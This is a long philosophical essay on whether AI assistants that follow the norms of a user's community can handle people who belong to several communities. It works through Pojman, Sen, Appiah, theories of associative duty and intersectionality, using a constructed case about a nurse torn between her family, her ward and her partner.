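# Users with several communities: plural and intersecting identities as a problem for AI guidance that follows community norms

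## What is community-relative guidance, and why do several memberships make it difficult?

Community-relative guidance is advice or action by an AI system that follows the norms of the user's community. An assistant of this kind would learn or guess which community the user belongs to, then answer questions about marriage, debt or the care of an ageing parent by the rules its members accept, rather than by a single code for everybody. The idea grew out of a debate about whose values AI systems should follow, and it appeals to people who think most systems today follow the values of a small and wealthy part of the world.

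Hardly anyone belongs to only one community. Membership here means belonging to any group that expects certain conduct of its members, whether or not the person chose to belong. A woman can be a daughter, a Catholic, a Ghanaian, a nurse and a lesbian at once. Having several memberships causes no noticeable difficulty while the groups expect the same things of her. But when her family expects one thing and her church or employer expects another, an assistant told to follow her community's norms has no clear instruction.

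### One set of values presented as universal

Relational and decolonial writers on AI start from the objection that values presented as universal often are not. Decolonial theory studies the patterns of power that outlived colonial rule, which it calls "coloniality". Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, apply it to machine learning and argue that universal ethics often generalises the framework of whoever is dominant. They point to a review of AI ethics guidelines that found little representation of Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. They also note that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because they did not see their priorities in it. Training data clearly lean towards dominant groups too. English is the first language of about 5 per cent of the world's population, but *Socially Responsible Data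 for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) puts its share of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 93 per cent. Later models may have a better mix, and English text does not all express one morality.

Mohamed and colleagues call their alternative "pluriversal", a term from the decolonial theorist Walter Mignolo. It means that many ways of living and knowing should coexist without any one becoming the standard for all. They ask AI researchers to examine the assumptions in their own technical work, and to learn from people at the edges of the industry as well as teach them. They also want political communities strong enough to contest a system or have it withdrawn.

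Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, blames a deeper habit of thought, which is to picture the knower as a detached observer who reaches truths that hold for all times and places. She traces this picture to Descartes and Newton. In her account, the observer is a Western white man whose own position is mistaken for neutrality. She proposes relationality instead, the idea that people exist in a web of relations and know things from inside it. Her view belongs to relational ethics, which holds that what a person should do depends on their relationships and not only on individual rights or welfare.

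Birhane's advice is mostly for people who build systems. For instance, she cites a study in which pedestrian-detection software made more errors with dark-skinned people than with light-skinned people. The usual remedy is a more balanced dataset. Birhane would first ask what the detector is for, who gains from it and who gets hurt. She would start with the people who stand to get hurt, because she thinks they are best placed to recognise the harm.

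One of her sources is Ubuntu, a philosophy of sub-Saharan Africa best known through John Mbiti's phrase "I am because we are". Sabelo Mhlambi has used it to criticize AI. His abstract, as it appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, ties the development of AI to the traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi draws an alternative from Ubuntu, in which the effort someone puts into relations with other people marks them as a person. He concludes that the harms of automated decision-making are in essence violations of this relational personhood, according to *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In practice, he said in an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), a process that looks for fairness and consensus will be slow,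 and the system's builders should attend to the dignity of everyone it affects.

### Context matters, or the community decides

All of these writers claim that context and relationships matter to what is right. The claim that the norms of a user's community set the standard of what is right for that user is much stronger. The philosopher Pojman (2001) draws a similar distinction in *A Critique of Ethical Relativism*, an extract from his ethics textbook, between a weak and a strong thesis of dependency. The weak thesis is that the way a principle applies depends on a culture's circumstances, history and beliefs, while the strong thesis is that the principles themselves depend on the culture. Someone who believes in universal principles can consistently accept the weak thesis.

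An assistant that asks about a user's income, relatives and local customs before it answers is acting on the weak claim. If the user belongs to several communities, the assistant has more to ask about but faces no special difficulty. Multiple memberships become a problem under the strong claim, because the community's norms then determine the answer.

Not all of the critics make the strong claim, and some of the best known come close to rejecting it. Birhane writes that her view is not a call for relativism; she objects to final answers in a world that keeps changing. She grants people at the margins authority to recognise injustice, which is very different from authority over how a fellow member should live. Mhlambi's objection rests on a view of what any person is, so it uses Ubuntu as a general standard, though one that comes from Africa. Mohamed and colleagues warn against crude binaries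 such as "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed, and they praise alliances "outside possessive forms of belonging". That seems at odds with sorting users by community as if each community owned its members.

Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to community-relative guidance. She holds that what is right may vary with the moment, the place and the people, and she presents Ubuntu as a test on which right actions connect people rather than separate them. She also adopts a rule from clinical ethics that lets someone breach an ethical principle if the breach will probably strengthen communal relationships. But she treats community as an objective standard that should guide what the majority wants, so neither a village vote nor the customs of the group in which the user grew up would settle what is right. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative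 AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, raises a relational worry that does not concern norms, asking what becomes of relational personhood when many everyday conversations pass through machines that simulate social life without sharing in it.

The strong claim seems to come in mostly through design. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, propose that developers build long relationships with communities. They mention in passing that cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as someone from a stated culture would, can reduce Western bias in the output of large models. Their subject is trust, and they do not argue that a culture's norms should bind the user. Still, a model with such an instruction takes its standard from the named culture, and a company that wants to answer the decolonial complaint will find the instruction far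 cheaper than years of consultation. Community-relative guidance could become common this way without anyone having defended it.

Community-relative guidance can be defended on the grounds that, if supposedly universal values are really one group's values, an assistant that ignores the norms of the user's community applies another community's instead, most likely its makers'. The user at least grew up with her own community's norms and has to go on living among people who hold them. This is a serious argument even when she belongs to several communities. But some objections to community-relative guidance would apply even if everyone had only one. Pojman points to the problem of the reformer, who on a relativist view must be wrong whenever she opposes her society.

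### The one-community assumption

The strong claim assumes that each user belongs to exactly one community. Let c(u) be the community of user u, and let N(c) be the set of actions that the norms of community c accept in a given situation. Community-relative guidance then directs u to some action in N(c(u)). This formula works only if c is a function, with exactly one output for each user. If u belongs to three communities, there are three sets of acceptable actions, and the formula does not determine which set to use or what u should do when the three sets have no action in common.

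Amugongo and colleagues define a community as any group of people with social ties, whether those ties come from a shared locality, a religious or ethnic identity, or common practices of solidarity. The definition is sensible, but under it one person will often belong to several communities. For example, a Methodist from Kumasi who lives in Leeds and is a member of a trade union there belongs to at least four.

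Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, have given much thought to disagreement between people. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can judge a system aligned without asking for whom. He traces misalignment to three sources, one of which is the plurality of "principals", the developers, users, regulators and affected groups whose interests a system might serve. He is concerned with conflicts between these parties, so his account does not easily fit a user who is torn between her own roles as a niece and a partner.

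Language technology has a similar problem. Smart and colleagues describe technologists as assuming that languages are discrete and countable, with agreed names and clear boundaries. An international standard assigns languages three-letter codes, and identification software gives each text one label. Speech in much of the world does not divide up that way. Contact between neighbours produces creoles and blends, variation can run continuously along several dimensions at once, and a colonial border separates the Hausa speakers of Nigeria from those of Niger. This proves nothing about morals, but a database field that allows only one value records only one even for people who would have given several.

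### An old objection to relativism

Philosophers raised the problem of several memberships against cultural relativism long before it applied to AI. Cultural relativism is the view that moral judgments hold only relative to a culture. Pojman objects that cultures have no clear boundaries, especially in a pluralistic society, and that one person may belong to several. His example is Mary, a U.S. citizen and Roman Catholic who is considering an abortion. If she has it, she does wrong as a Catholic but not, under the law at the time Pojman wrote, as a citizen.

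Pojman also gives the example of John, who belongs to a racist fraternity, a university that accepts equal rights, a surrounding town that may reject them, and a nation that accepts them. Whether John must treat his black fellow students as equals depends on which community's norms apply. If the town rejects equal rights, the answer changes at every step from the fraternity out to the nation. Pojman concludes that the question of what John should do has lost its "action-guiding function". Santa Clara University's teaching text *Foundations of Ethical Judgment* makes the same objection, using the example of someone whose country is at war and whose church opposes the war.

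In *Cultural Relativism*, Tilley (2000) calls a judgment valid for a group when it is true and the group's members cannot evade it by protesting that it concerns only other people. He assumes that whatever is valid for a group is valid for each member. If "abortion is wrong" is valid for Catholics and "abortion is not wrong" is valid for American citizens, then both judgments are valid for Mary, an American Catholic, and she can dismiss neither. Tilley also defines agent relativism, the view that "this action is right" is true if and only if the action accords with the cultural norms of the person who performs it. This definition presupposes one set of norms per person. If a person has two sets that disagree about an action, the statement that it is right comes out both true and false.

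Mary is not an ideal example, though, because her country permits abortion but does not require it. If she continues the pregnancy, she breaks no rule of either community. John, as Pojman describes him, can likewise satisfy all four of his groups by treating everyone as an equal, since the racist ones merely release him from that duty. An assistant could advise both of them by the crude rule of doing what the strictest community demands. Under this rule, whichever group prohibits most would decide every question, which is a bad consequence, but the rule does produce an answer. The war is a harder case, at least if the country conscripts, because one community then requires what the other forbids. The objection has its full force only in cases like this.

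The relativist can easily answer the charge of contradiction, since an act can be right relative to one group and wrong relative to another, just as it can be legal in one country and illegal in the next. Tilley distinguishes two versions of this answer. In the first, truth itself is relative, so it is true for Catholics that abortion is wrong and true for Americans that it is not. In the second, truth is not relative, but the judgment tacitly refers to a group, so "abortion is wrong" is short for something like "abortion is wrong when Catholics do it". In either version, Mary can accept both judgments without contradicting herself.

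The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't help Mary, who already knew that her church and her country disagreed and wanted to know what to do. Driving on the left is right in Britain and wrong in France, and drivers can cope with this because they are in only one country at a time and follow the rule of that country. Mary, however, belongs to her church and her country at the same time. To answer her, we need to identify her governing membership, which is the membership whose norms settle a question when several apply. The claim that right and wrong are relative to groups does not, on its own, provide a way to identify it.

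Pojman considers letting the individual choose a primary group as a repair, but he thinks it fails. A hired killer could identify with Murder, Incorporated whenever he felt like killing, and two or three students could found a fraternity that approves of cheating in exams. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen views choice among one's affiliations much more favourably, though not in defence of relativism.

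### The case of Ama

A constructed case avoids the weakness in Mary's. Ama is a nurse in Leeds, in the north of England. She comes from an Akan family in Kumasi, in Ghana, and in Leeds she lives with a woman. An uncle has died. Her family asks her to pay a large share of the funeral and to come without her partner. Ama asks an AI assistant what she should do, and she has four options:

| Option | Her lineage | Her profession | Her partnership |
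|---|---|---|---|
| A: pay the large share and travel alone | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| B: pay the large share and stay at work | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| C: pay nothing and stay at work | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| D: travel with her partner and give a small sum on which the two agree | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The profession rejects A and D because the ward is short-staffed. All of these rules are invented for the example and do not describe what Akan people or nurses think. Real families, wards and couples would disagree among themselves about most of them.

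In the notation above, the sets of acceptable actions are {A, B} for the lineage, {B, C} for the profession and {C, D} for the partnership. The lineage and the partnership have no option in common, so Ama cannot satisfy both. The crude rule that worked for Mary fails here because every option, including staying at home, breaks at least one community's rules. The three sets could be combined by counting or weighing, but either method needs a reason that the sets themselves do not contain.

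In a real case, a sensible adviser would look for a fifth option, such as a swapped shift or payment in instalments, and would often find one. The example's stipulations rule out such options so that no practical solution can remove the conflict of norms.

Suppose that the assistant follows community norms and has a single field for Ama's community. If the field holds "Akan", the assistant should recommend A or B, and she pays the large share. If it holds the couple, the assistant should recommend C or D, and she does not. Her question is the same in both cases, and the recommendation changes only because of an entry that she may never have seen. If the field holds "nurse", the assistant should recommend B or C. Both keep her on the ward and differ only in whether she pays the large share or nothing, which is one of the two things her family and her partner disagree about.

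## May a person choose which membership governs?

When Ama's communities disagree, an assistant could ask her which one should settle the question and advise her accordingly. In his 1998 Oxford lecture "Reason Before Identity", the economist Amartya Sen argued that this choice belongs to the individual, and he expanded the argument in *Identity and Violence* (2006). He was criticizing politicians who treat citizens as members of one religion, and philosophers who hold that people discover their identity instead of choosing it.

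### Sen's argument, step by step

Sen (2000) starts from the fact that everyone belongs to many groups. In *La razón antes que la identidad*, the Spanish text of his Oxford lecture, he imagines a woman who is Italian, a feminist, a vegetarian, a novelist, a fiscal conservative, a jazz fan and a Londoner.

None of a person's memberships automatically comes first. If someone tells a woman that she is Italian above all, she can ask why the line should run around Italy and not around Europe, or why anyone should group people by nation here at all, when grouping them by profession or belief would put her in different company. Whoever insists on one group has to give a reason, and a reason that is good in one situation may be poor in the next. A passage from *Identity and Violence*, which appears in First Things' *Diverse identity*, denies that any single membership "can be taken to be the person's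 only identity".

Sen rejects the view he calls singular identity. In *Sen's Identities* (2008), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah distinguishes a crude and a subtle form of this view, both of which Sen rejects. The crude form gives one affiliation priority in every situation. The subtle form lets the priority change with the situation, but treats the right affiliation for each situation as already fixed, as if only nationality or religion could count in politics. An assistant with a single field for the user's community makes the crude mistake. An assistant that applied the lineage's norms to every question about funerals and the profession's norms to every question about shifts would make the subtle one.

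If nothing ranks a person's memberships in advance, she has to rank them herself. Sen calls this identity prioritization, and *Duties of social identity* (Madva, Gasdaglis and Doberneck 2023) divides it into two decisions. The person first decides which of her groups matter to her at all. A fourth-generation Lebanese American, for instance, may know little about Lebanon and attach little importance to the connection. The person then decides how much each remaining group should count in the situation at hand.

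Sen's own examples are everyday ones. A vegetarian French citizen living in the United States will find that being vegetarian matters more when she goes out to dinner, and being French matters more when she goes to the consulate. In another example, a woman wants London's transport improved because she lives there, but as a fiscal conservative she also wants public spending kept down.

Nobody at the consulate asks about meat, so it is clear which membership is relevant there, and the vegetarian gives nothing up. The Londoner has two memberships that bear on the same question, and she has to weigh them because the setting doesn't determine which one governs. Ama's question about the funeral is like the Londoner's, so we can't assume it is as easy as the consulate case.

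In his lecture to the British Academy in November 2000, Sen called identities "competing" when they belong to the same category, as two citizenships do, and "non-competing" when they belong to different ones, such as profession and citizenship. Non-competing identities do not conflict over belonging, but they can still compete for priority when the person "has to do one thing or another". Ama can be Akan, a nurse and a partner without strain until the family names a date and she has to decide which identity takes priority.

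In an interview with Prospect magazine, Sen said that people also have to determine what kind of context they are in, and gave the example of a football match that falls at the same time as something important like voting. Ama's question could count as a family occasion, a staffing problem or a test of her household. Each description favours a different membership, so whoever describes the situation does part of the ranking. If the assistant describes it, the assistant has a good deal of influence over a choice that is supposed to be Ama's.

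Madva and colleagues wonder whether the Londoner should be thinking about her identity at all. Sen has her ask which of her identities to favor, but she could ask instead whether the transport scheme is worth its cost. Madva and colleagues allow that some people have good identity-based reasons for supporting a local project, but their doubt applies to Ama too. How badly the family needs the money and who would cover her shifts are facts about other people, and she could settle much of her problem by finding them out before she ranked anything.

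### A freedom and a responsibility

One way Sen describes prioritization is as a "peculiarly important liberty", a person's freedom to decide her own loyalties among the groups she belongs to. On this view, nobody should force or trick her into thinking that membership in a group has already decided her politics or her priorities. Madva and colleagues, who criticize Sen on most other points, think he is clearly right about this.

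More often, they say, Sen treats it as an obligation. His reason is that people who believe they have no choice go along with whatever their group does, and old customs escape scrutiny. In the Oxford lecture he says that unequal treatment of women often survives because the woman's subordinate role has become part of an identity that everyone accepts without reflection. Unexamined identities can also change fast. Sen, who was a young teenager in India in the mid-1940s, remembers people who were broadly Indian in January and narrowly Hindu or Muslim by March, and the killing that followed. He thinks people in such cases "discover" a new and hostile identity without examining it, and he calls the denial of choice an abdication of responsibility.

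Another argument in Sen's lecture applies to guidance by community norms, though he did not have that in mind. People readily assume that Africans and Asians must reason as their communities do, though hardly anyone assumes that a person born in England to an Anglican, conservative family must reason as Anglicans and conservatives do. They often make this assumption out of respect, and then admire those who keep to tradition for resisting the West. Sen replies that keeping to tradition counts as resistance only if those people could have done otherwise. An assistant that gave users in Leeds the advice they asked for, and users from Kumasi the advice of their elders, would repeat the assumption he is attacking, though its builders might well believe they were correcting a Western bias.

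Sen saw something similar in British policy after the 2005 London bombings, when the government dealt with Muslim citizens through clerics and religious organisations. He told Prospect that Bangladeshis had arrived in Britain with a strong identity based on language, literature and secular politics, and that officials then classified them only as Muslims. He called the result "plural monoculturalism".

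Kenan Malik, a reviewer who interviewed Sen, agreed that official policy imposed a single identity on Bangladeshis, but objected that many of them had also chosen to see themselves primarily as Muslim, partly because older political attachments had weakened. He asked whether Sen respected a choice only when it was the right one. Sen answered that people often make choices under pressure and without reflection, and compared this to Karl Marx's idea of false consciousness.

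That answer makes Sen's view awkward to build into an assistant. Suppose Ama says her lineage comes first. A strict follower of Sen would want to know whether she had thought about it. But if an assistant questioned users who put their families first and took users who put their careers first at their word, it would not be leaving the choice to them. Asking everyone the same question would be fair, but many people would find it tiresome.

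Reflection also does not guarantee a good choice. Madva and colleagues point to white Southerners in the American Civil War who recognised that slavery was evil. On Sen's view they should have put the nation above their state, but many knowingly did the reverse. Madva and colleagues also object that Sen cites no social-scientific evidence that a mistaken theory of identity causes violence, and they cite research suggesting that people drawn into extremism usually arrive at it through a long and fairly reflective search for meaning.

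### Choice under constraint

Sen holds that appearance, circumstances and history limit everyone's choice of identity. A Jew in Nazi Germany might have wished to pass as a Christian, and an African American facing a lynch mob might have wished to be of another race. In the Oxford lecture, Sen says that such redefinitions may not have been available, and that the people concerned might not even have been able to see themselves that way. He treats these limits as an economist would, since any theory of choice begins by describing the constraints on the person choosing, and their existence does not show that she has no choice. He adds that a choice of priorities need not be permanent.

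Mozaffar Qizilbash, an economist and philosopher at the University of York, thinks that Sen's argument implies even fewer constraints than this suggests. Qizilbash (2014), in *Identity, Reason and Choice*, separates three things that the word "identity" can mean:

- self-perception, or how a person sees herself
- perceived identity, or how other people see her
- social affiliation, or the groups to which she is attached

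He claims that Sen's argument implies only minimal constraints, and that some of Sen's remarks about perceived identity and social context do not establish any others. The victim of a lynch mob, for example, cannot change what the mob sees, but that is mainly a fact about perceived identity. It puts no obvious limit on how much his race matters to him when he decides how to vote or whom to marry.

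Qizilbash also extends the choice to how identities are described. Madva and colleagues quote his discussion of British Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when some politicians and some Muslim groups told them to be either British or Muslim. Some British Muslims looked for ways to be both. Qizilbash counts this as a reasoned choice too, because they rejected the terms on which others had offered the options. Madva and colleagues reply that "choice" may be a poor word for something that involves interpretation and discovery. Their larger objection is that memberships may not be separate enough to rank.

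His three notions also show the limits of Ama's freedom. She can decide how she sees herself, but her relatives will go on seeing her as a niece. How far she controls her affiliation with the lineage is less clear, because it consists partly of what other people do, such as inviting her, telling her the news and counting on her. She can loosen it, but hardly alone or quickly.

### Do people discover who they are?

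In philosophy, Sen argues against the communitarians, a loose group of thinkers who hold that communities shape people more deeply than liberal theories of free choice allow. His main example is the American political philosopher Michael Sandel. Sen quotes him describing community as part of what people are, and as an attachment they discover rather than choose as they would a voluntary association. On this view, a person arrives at her goals by coming to understand herself. Sen finds it hard to believe that nobody ever makes a real choice about identity. He points to Gandhi, who he says decided to put his identification with Indians seeking independence above his identity as a lawyer trained in English justice.

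The criticism fits the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor less well. The review in Prospect quotes a line from his essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), "There is a certain way of being human that is my way", and takes it to mean that the identity comes first and the person follows. But in the essay, the line describes the modern ideal of authenticity, and Taylor goes on to say that each person should live in her own way and not imitate anyone else. He also holds that people work out their identities in dialogue, and sometimes in struggle, with those who matter to them, rather than letting a community decide.

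In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), Sandel describes citizens whom several communities claim at once, and he treats the ability to find one's way among conflicting obligations as a virtue that modern life requires, so he does not hold the singular view either. Madva and colleagues agree with the philosopher Ranjoo Herr that few if any communitarians believe each person has only one identity. They conclude that Sen is really objecting to rigid ranking, the idea that some memberships must always come before others. Many religious and political movements do rank memberships this way.

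Sen and the communitarians still disagree, more narrowly, about where priorities come from. Sen says that an Australian citizen of Indian origin has to decide whether to cheer for Australia or India in a cricket match, and cannot simply discover the answer. Madva and colleagues find this implausible as a description of what happens to people, and they seem right. Most spectators find out whom they support by noticing what they feel when a wicket falls. Similarly, Ama may not know how much the lineage means to her until she imagines missing the funeral.

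Sen (2019), in *On Being a Bengali*, uses a novel by Rabindranath Tagore to illustrate that discovering an identity still leaves a person with choices to make. Its hero, Gora, grows up fiercely defending Hindu tradition. Then the woman he takes for his mother tells him that his parents were Irish, that mutineers killed them in 1857, and that an Indian family adopted him. Even after this major discovery, he has to decide whether to go on championing Hindu conservatism, and how much weight to give his nationality, his class and his Irish parents. He decides to see himself as an Indian without caste or sect.

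Communitarians also reply that nobody can reason about identity from a neutral standpoint, because the standards a person uses to judge her upbringing come partly from that upbringing. Sen agrees that culture influences a person's reasoning but says it does not determine it. Cultures also contain a great deal of internal disagreement. In the Oxford lecture he mentions that Sanskrit and Pali may have a larger literature of atheism and agnosticism than any other classical language, although people often think of Indian traditions as essentially religious. The political philosopher Bhikhu Parekh seeks a middle position. According to the British Academy's *Reason and Identity*, a notice of his lecture, identity affects which reasons a person finds relevant and persuasive, and a theory that takes this seriously risks putting identity beyond criticism.

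### Appiah's criticisms

Appiah agrees with most of Sen's conclusions, but he first objects that several of the things Sen lists as his identities are not identities. Sen counts himself an Asian, an economist, a man, an Indian citizen, a believer in secularism and democracy, a defender of gay and lesbian rights and a non-believer in an afterlife, among other things. For Appiah, thinking that someone has a Polish identity, and not merely Polish ancestors, means thinking that there are things she ought or ought not to do because she is Polish. He calls these expectations "norms of identification". They need not be moral, and his example is the American expectation that men will not wear lipstick. He does not count being a democrat as an identity, because it carries no expectations beyond those that follow from believing in democracy. He also excludes being an Indian citizen, which he considers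 a legal status.

Only a group with norms of its own can tell a member to do something, so the distinction reduces the number of memberships that could govern. It also exposes a weakness in Sen's examples. By Appiah's test, fiscal conservatism looks like a mere description, since the term just means wanting low public spending. The Londoner's conflict is then largely between two opinions of her own, and she can revise one without letting anybody down. Ama's relatives, however, have expectations of her and will notice if she doesn't meet them. Still, an assistant should not use Appiah's distinction to decide which memberships to consider, because citizenship and professional registration bring legal duties whether or not they count as identities.

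He also denies that solidarity is what makes a group an identity. Homosexuals in a homophobic culture, he says, learned to regard themselves and each other with contempt, and achieved solidarity only later, in the 1960s and 1970s. So a person can have an identity, and face other people's expectations about it, without feeling any warmth towards the group. Asking users which communities they feel close to will miss such cases.

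Other people enforce these norms, including people outside the group. Both whites and blacks have enforced racial expectations, and anyone who departs from them can expect disapproval or worse. If Ama ranked the lineage low, her aunts would still be angry. Appiah thinks such pressure makes it much harder for people to shape their lives by their own reasons. Sen's theory can treat this pressure as a constraint, but his examples seldom include anyone who will punish the chooser.

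Appiah's most damaging point against Sen is that believers can accept that they have many memberships and still deny that they are free to decide how much weight their religion has. A Salafi Muslim, he says, can agree that he is also a father, an engineer and an Egyptian (my examples) and still hold that this decision is not his. His community has norms for ranking communities, and those norms put it first. Families can have such norms too. So an assistant that asks Ama to choose has already sided against any community that holds that the choice is not hers. That may be the right side to take, but it needs a defence from outside those communities. Sen offers one based on individual freedom.

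### When the setting chooses

Appiah also doubts that reasoning decides much in practice. Many tolerant, cosmopolitan Bosnians would have agreed with Sen before Yugoslavia collapsed, he writes, but some quickly turned to ethnic and religious loyalties once the economy failed. He thinks that situations often explain conduct better than values do, and he cites Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment at Stanford University, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. That evidence now looks weaker, because Thibault Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, used the archives to show that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners.

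Experiments on priming test the idea more directly. Priming means reminding people of something, often without their noticing, to see whether they behave differently. In *Social Identity and Preferences*, Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2010) studied whether reminding people of a group they belong to changes their economic choices. Some laboratory subjects answered background questions that brought their ethnicity, race or gender to mind, and others answered neutral ones. Everyone then chose between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later, and between safe and risky amounts. Asian Americans reminded of their ethnicity made more patient choices, as did Black subjects from non-immigrant families reminded of their race. The reminder did not have this effect on Black subjects from immigrant families. Reminders of gender affected neither kind of choice.

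Margaret Shih, Todd Pittinsky and Nalini Ambady had earlier come closer to Ama's situation by reminding people who shared two memberships of one or the other. In *Stereotype Susceptibility* (1999) they gave a mathematics test to 46 Asian American women. Those reminded of being Asian got 54 per cent of the questions they attempted right, compared with 49 per cent for the control group and 43 per cent for those reminded of being women.

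These results call for caution. Two teams repeated the mathematics study in 2014 with larger samples. One, with 158 women, found the effect only after excluding participants who did not know the stereotypes, and the other, with 139, did not find it. The experiments by Benjamin and colleagues do not seem to have had a large direct replication. They were not in the best-known replication project in experimental economics, by Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016), because it drew its 18 studies from 2011 to 2014. The evidence on professional identity is also mixed. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked 128 bank employees to toss coins in private and report the results, and paid them for winning tosses. Those reminded of their jobs reported 58.2 per cent wins and the others 51.6 per cent. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) did not find the effect when they ran the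 test with bankers in other regions.

At most, then, the setting sometimes nudges people towards one membership, and nobody can say with confidence by how much. Being patient about money is also very different from deciding what one owes an uncle's family. Still, the finding would matter for an assistant that relied on the user's own ranking. If it asked Ama about her relatives and the funeral customs before asking which community mattered most, and that order affected her answer, it would be reporting back to her a priority that it had helped to produce. Its designers could easily check for this by varying the order across many users.

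### Choosing an adviser and ending a duty

When Sen says that people decide the priority of their affiliations, he could mean either of two powers. One is the power to decide whose advice to take. Ama clearly has this power, and could ask the assistant to reason as an Akan elder would, or as a nursing regulator would. The other is the supposed power to decide what she owes, so that ranking the lineage low would end her obligations to it. Choosing an adviser does not change what she owes, just as a borrower can choose which lawyer to consult, or consult none, and still owes the debt until she pays it or the lender forgives it.

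In the Oxford lecture, Sen quotes the novelist E. M. Forster, who hoped that, if he had to betray either his country or his friend, he would have the guts to betray his country. Forster puts friendship first but still calls that choice a betrayal of his country.

Whether Ama owes her kin anything is a question about associative duties, which people have because of a relationship or a group, without having agreed to them. Philosophers disagree about whether such duties exist. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) that they do. He says that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing the other person's needs as special reasons to act. He also claims that a relationship creates responsibilities when a person has good reason to value it, whether or not she does, so a neglectful father cannot escape his duties by not caring about his children. On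 this view, a person who has no good reason, on balance, to value a relationship, perhaps because it is degrading, has no such duties.

On Scheffler's view, Ama's duty to her lineage depends on whether she has reason to value the tie, not on how she ranks it. If an uncle paid her school fees and her cousins still ring her every week, she probably has reason to value it, even if she ranks it low. If the family has treated her cruelly for years, the duty may already have ended, however she ranks the tie.

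Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, tests the group rather than a person's tie to it. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he argues that social practice can attach real obligations to membership of a family or community, but only if members can regard their responsibilities as special to the group, owed personally to one another, and based on a general concern for each member's well-being that is equal for all. His example is a culture where fathers choose husbands for their daughters but not wives for their sons. If the practice assumes that daughters matter less, it creates no obligation. If people there sincerely believe that daughters matter equally and that the practice protects them, Dworkin thinks a daughter may have a real obligation, though her freedom can outweigh it. If she marries against her father's wishes, she still owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology.

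In Ama's case, the test can separate the family's request for money from its request that she leave her partner behind. The request for money may pass if relatives ask the same of everyone who earns what she earns and would do the same for her. The request that she come alone looks much weaker, at least if her cousins bring their husbands and wives. She might then owe the money without having to leave her partner behind. Ranking lineage against partnership would not produce that answer, because it would settle all the family's requests together.

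John Simmons, the sceptic in this debate, argues in *Associative Political Obligations* (1996) against the idea that citizens must obey the state simply because they are members of it. He denies that a local practice can create moral duties on its own authority. People can feel bound by a role, and define themselves by it, without having any duty to carry it out. What looks like a duty of membership must rest on something else, such as a promise, a debt of gratitude or a general duty to help people in need. If Simmons is right, Ama's membership of her lineage may not in itself give her any duties to it. But if she promised her uncle that she would help to bury him, or if his widow cannot pay for the burial, she owes something for those reasons, however she ranks her memberships.

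The three philosophers disagree about whether Ama has a duty and where it comes from, but on all three views she cannot end such a duty by deciding that the lineage matters less to her. Her relatives could release her from it, since people can usually waive what others owe them personally, and it may be worth asking them to. The duty could also end if the tie decayed over years of estrangement. Some memberships, such as nursing, have a formal way out, though a nurse who resigns normally has to work out her notice.

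Sen could accept all of this by treating a ranking as a judgment. Ama would place her partner above her lineage because she had concluded that her partner's claim was weightier this time. She could be right, and free to act on that conclusion, but her lineage would still have a claim on her. An assistant that had recorded only her preference would tell her that she need not pay. An assistant that distinguished her preference from her duty would tell her that she may reasonably decide not to pay the large share, but that she should tell her cousins herself before the funeral.

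The difference is sharpest for an assistant built on the strong claim that the norms of the user's community determine what is right for her. If she also chooses the community, she chooses what is right, and can change it whenever a duty becomes inconvenient. This is the problem raised by Pojman's hired killer, who joins Murder, Incorporated to make his killing permissible. Sen avoids it because he never held the strong claim. He treats a community's norms as considerations for a person to examine, and thinks that what she ought to do depends on the reasons she finds. Designers who want to use his argument for letting users choose would have to give up the idea that the chosen community's norms determine what is right.

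## Can memberships be separated well enough to choose between them?

Sen asks a person to decide which of her groups matter to her and how much each should count, which assumes that she can consider them one at a time. Ama's case makes this doubtful. Her relatives want her to attend the funeral without her partner, and they would probably not ask that of a nephew with a wife. Her lineage makes this request only because she is a woman who lives with a woman. Listing lineage and partnership separately leaves out the reason they conflict.

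Intersectionality is the view that memberships such as race and gender combine to create situations that cannot be understood by adding up the effects of each one. Black feminists in the United States had made this point for over a century before the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named it in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989).

### Black women at General Motors

Crenshaw's best-known example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors and their union over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit described the plant's history in its 1977 opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It kept women off most of the assembly line but employed some, none of them Black, to make car seats in the cushion room. The company then hired 6 Black women for production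 work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 by laying off workers it had hired after May 1968, including every Black woman in production.

The women argued that a "last hired, first fired" rule prolonged the effects of the earlier refusal to hire them. The trial judge would not hear a claim on behalf of Black women as such. He would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim, partly because the plant had employed women, though white ones, since before the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

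The judge thought the women's race claim was viable, but wanted them to pursue it through another suit against General Motors. The women objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. When the judge in the other suit refused to combine the two, the first judge dismissed the race claim but left the women free to bring it again. Writers often say, as Madva and colleagues do, that he also found no race discrimination because the company had hired Black men. The accurate version is less neat, but it still supports Crenshaw, because the judge offered the women a remedy only for what they had in common with Black men.

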